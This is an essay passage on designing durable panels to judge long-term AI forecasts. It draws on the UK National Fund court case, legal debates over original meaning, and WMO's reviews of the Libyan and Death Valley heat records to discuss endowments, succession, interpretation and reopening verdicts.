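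The trustee wanted to spend the National Fund on general charitable work. The Attorney General, who represents the public interest in charity cases, wanted to use it to pay off part of the national debt, which would save about £5.6 million a year in interest. Lewison accepted that the effect on the debt would be negligible, but he and two other appeal judges upheld the Attorney General's plan. Farrer's deed had let the trustees use part of the fund to reduce the debt in a national emergency, so the court could make this secondary purpose the main one. GB News' *UK turns to 100-year-old fund to pay off £607million of national debt* reports that the government has since used the money to cancel £607.4 million of its bonds.

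A panel's founders should write down their second choice. They could specify that if nobody can answer the question by 2100, the trustees should publish the evidence file and spend the remaining money on judging other AI forecasts. Without such a clause, a court might have to guess what the founders would have wanted, which could take years. The Attorney General applied in 2018, and the appeal did not end until November 2023. A panel that mainly settles private bets might not count as a charity, in which case the court could not use this power to redirect its money.

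An endowment, a sum invested to pay future costs, can keep a panel from depending on annual donations. If a panel costs $100,000 a year and its investments earn 3% above inflation, it needs about $3.3 million to continue indefinitely. A panel that meets only once, in 2040, at a cost of $500,000 in today's money, needs about $331,000 now, or $435,000 if its investments earn only 1% above inflation. This costs much less, but the judges would get no practice. Founders also need legal advice before they let money accumulate for decades, since Parliament had to pass a special law before Farrer's fund could do so.

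The founding documents should also name a reserve appointing body. Long Now has this role in the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, but a panel meant to last longer needs someone to act if the reserve has closed too. Under the United Nations' model rules for commercial arbitration, if an appointing body fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days of a request, either party can ask the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to designate another body. An AI panel could use a similar deadline, provided each reserve has agreed in writing to serve.

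### When words change their meaning

Ellison argues in *The Curious Case of the National Fund* that changing attitudes to government debt influenced the High Court's ruling. Attitudes to AI could change at least as much. People often stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines have it, which would raise the standard for human-level AI. Companies could lower the standard by calling ordinary products AGI. Successors therefore have to decide whether to interpret a question as its writers meant it or as people understand it when they judge it.

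Courts have long argued about whether to read a text as people understood it when it was written. Canada's constitution of 1867 let the government appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that this excluded women, because nobody in 1867 would have understood the words to include them. A year later a higher court in London reversed the decision, comparing the constitution to a "living tree". Defenders of original meaning, such as the American judge Antonin Scalia, object that judges who update a text can replace its authors' views with their own. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that authors often intend a general idea, not their own examples of it. For example, a parent who tells her children to be fair wants them to do what is fair, even if some of her own beliefs about fairness are wrong.

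Both approaches can give odd results when scientific knowledge improves. A standard American glossary once defined a lightning discharge as a series of electrical processes within one second. According to WMO, its record-review committee's decision to accept a 2012 flash over France that lasted 7.74 seconds led to a new definition, with the word "continuously" in place of the time limit. A forecaster who said in 2010 that nobody would ever record a lightning discharge longer than one second would be right under the old definition but wrong under the new one. Dworkin's supporters could fairly say that whoever wrote the old definition had always meant a continuous discharge and was mistaken about how long one could last.

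Original meaning is the better standard for forecasting questions. A constitution has to govern people who are alive now, but a panel judges forecasters who could rely only on what the words meant when they read them. A literal reading can still defeat a question's purpose, as it might if the wager's 2001 definition of an unenhanced human disqualified everyone who uses a chatbot. Judges in 2040 should ask how a well-informed reader in 2026 would have decided the case if it had been described to her. If the modern meaning gives a different answer, they could publish that too, without using it for scoring.

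Founders can make this easier by deciding some test cases. They might agree on answers to 20 invented cases, such as an AI system that can do every office job but only in English, or one that needs a person to restart it each morning. They could publish ten with their reasons, so that forecasters know how strict the panel will be, and seal the other ten. New judges would decide all 20 without consulting the founders' answers, though they may already have seen the published ten. Suppose judges who apply the original standard match the founders on 90% of cases. Such a judge would have only about a 1% chance of matching on 14 or fewer, so a score that low suggests that a new judge understands the question differently. The appointing body could discuss the differences with her before she hears a real case.

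### Reopening old verdicts

A verdict can also look wrong decades later. For 90 years, the world's highest accepted temperature was 58°C, which an observer recorded at an Italian fort in El Azizia, Libya, on 13 September 1922. *World Heat Record Overturned* (Burt, 2012) describes how Burt and others persuaded WMO to review it. Thomas Peterson, who led WMO's climatology commission, was reluctant because people had already examined and widely accepted the record. But the man who wrote two earlier studies broadly supporting the reading had also been responsible for verifying it in 1922.

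The new committee had better evidence. In January 2011 Khalid El Fadli, the head of Libya's climate department, found the original log sheet. The handwriting changed two days before the record, and the new observer put the daily highs and lows in the wrong columns. From that day, El Azizia's highs averaged 7°C above those of the four other stations in the region. The observer was apparently using an unfamiliar replacement thermometer with a sliding marker 7°C long, so reading the wrong end of the marker would explain the difference. A computer reconstruction of the weather also showed that 58°C was far outside the plausible range. All 13 members voted in January 2012 to reject the record.

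The review nearly failed because it depended on El Fadli. The committee lost contact with him for six months during the Libyan revolution of 2011 and suspended its work. An AI panel could avoid this by keeping copies of its evidence in several countries.

*World Meteorological Organization Assessment of the Purported World Record 58°C Temperature Extreme* (El Fadli, Cerveny and colleagues, 2012) lists five concerns about the record: the instrument, the observer, the site, the poor match with other stations, and the poor match with later readings. None of these proves what the temperature was. *Libya loses worlds hottest place record* (Westcott, 2012) quotes the committee's view that "no definitive determination" was possible but that the concerns were enough to invalidate the record. A panel could use the same standard to withdraw a finding that human-level AI arrived in 2035. If the panel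 learned only that the tests were unreliable, it should change the verdict to "undecided" instead of "no".

Rejecting the Libyan reading made the record 56.7°C (134°F), reported from Death Valley, California, in July 1913. Burt was suspicious of that figure too. Spencer, Christy and Reid (2026), in *Death Valley Illusion*, compared Death Valley with weather stations at higher elevations over 102 years of July data and concluded that the 1913 reading was about 14°F too high. University of Alabama in Huntsville's *UAH Earth System Science Center researchers question world record for hottest temperature* gives their best estimate as 120°F, plus or minus 2°F, and describes their theory that a ranch foreman substituted readings from a thermometer on his veranda. Dan McEvoy, a climatologist who did not work on the study, told Live Science, in *Death Valley's 'world's hottest temperature' record*,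 that he found the case against 134°F convincing. But the record still stood in July 2026, according to Mersereau (2026), in *56.7°C*.

If WMO withdraws the temperature record, two readings of 130°F from 2020 and 2021 may take its place. A panel that decides which AI system first reached a milestone could also have to withdraw its answer and replace it, so it should check the next candidate just as carefully before announcing a replacement.

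WMO's rule is to investigate an old record when someone presents "new credible evidence", in Cerveny's words (WMO 2023). In practice, the country that holds the record has had a lot of influence. Libya did not officially accept the 1922 figure, and Burt believes this prompted the review. When Burt raised doubts about Death Valley in 2016, Cerveny deferred to a US committee, whose chairman was noncommittal, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. An AI panel shouldn't let a company decide whether its own milestone gets reviewed.

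The threshold for reviewing a verdict needs to be high, because repeated challenges can eventually overturn a correct one. If a panel reconsidered a correct verdict every year, with a 2% chance of reversing it each time, the chance of at least one reversal in 25 years would be about 40%. Challengers should have to produce evidence or a method that the original judges did not have. The Libyan log sheet and the weather reconstruction would qualify, but a change in the panel's membership would not.

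People who bet on an answer also need to know when they can spend their winnings. WMO (2023) recommends quick provisional assessments of possible records because a formal review often takes one to two years. A panel could publish a provisional verdict within weeks and a final one after two years, when bets would be paid. If the panel withdrew the final verdict in 2055, the winners would keep their money, but researchers could recalculate the forecasters' Brier scores or drop the question from their records.
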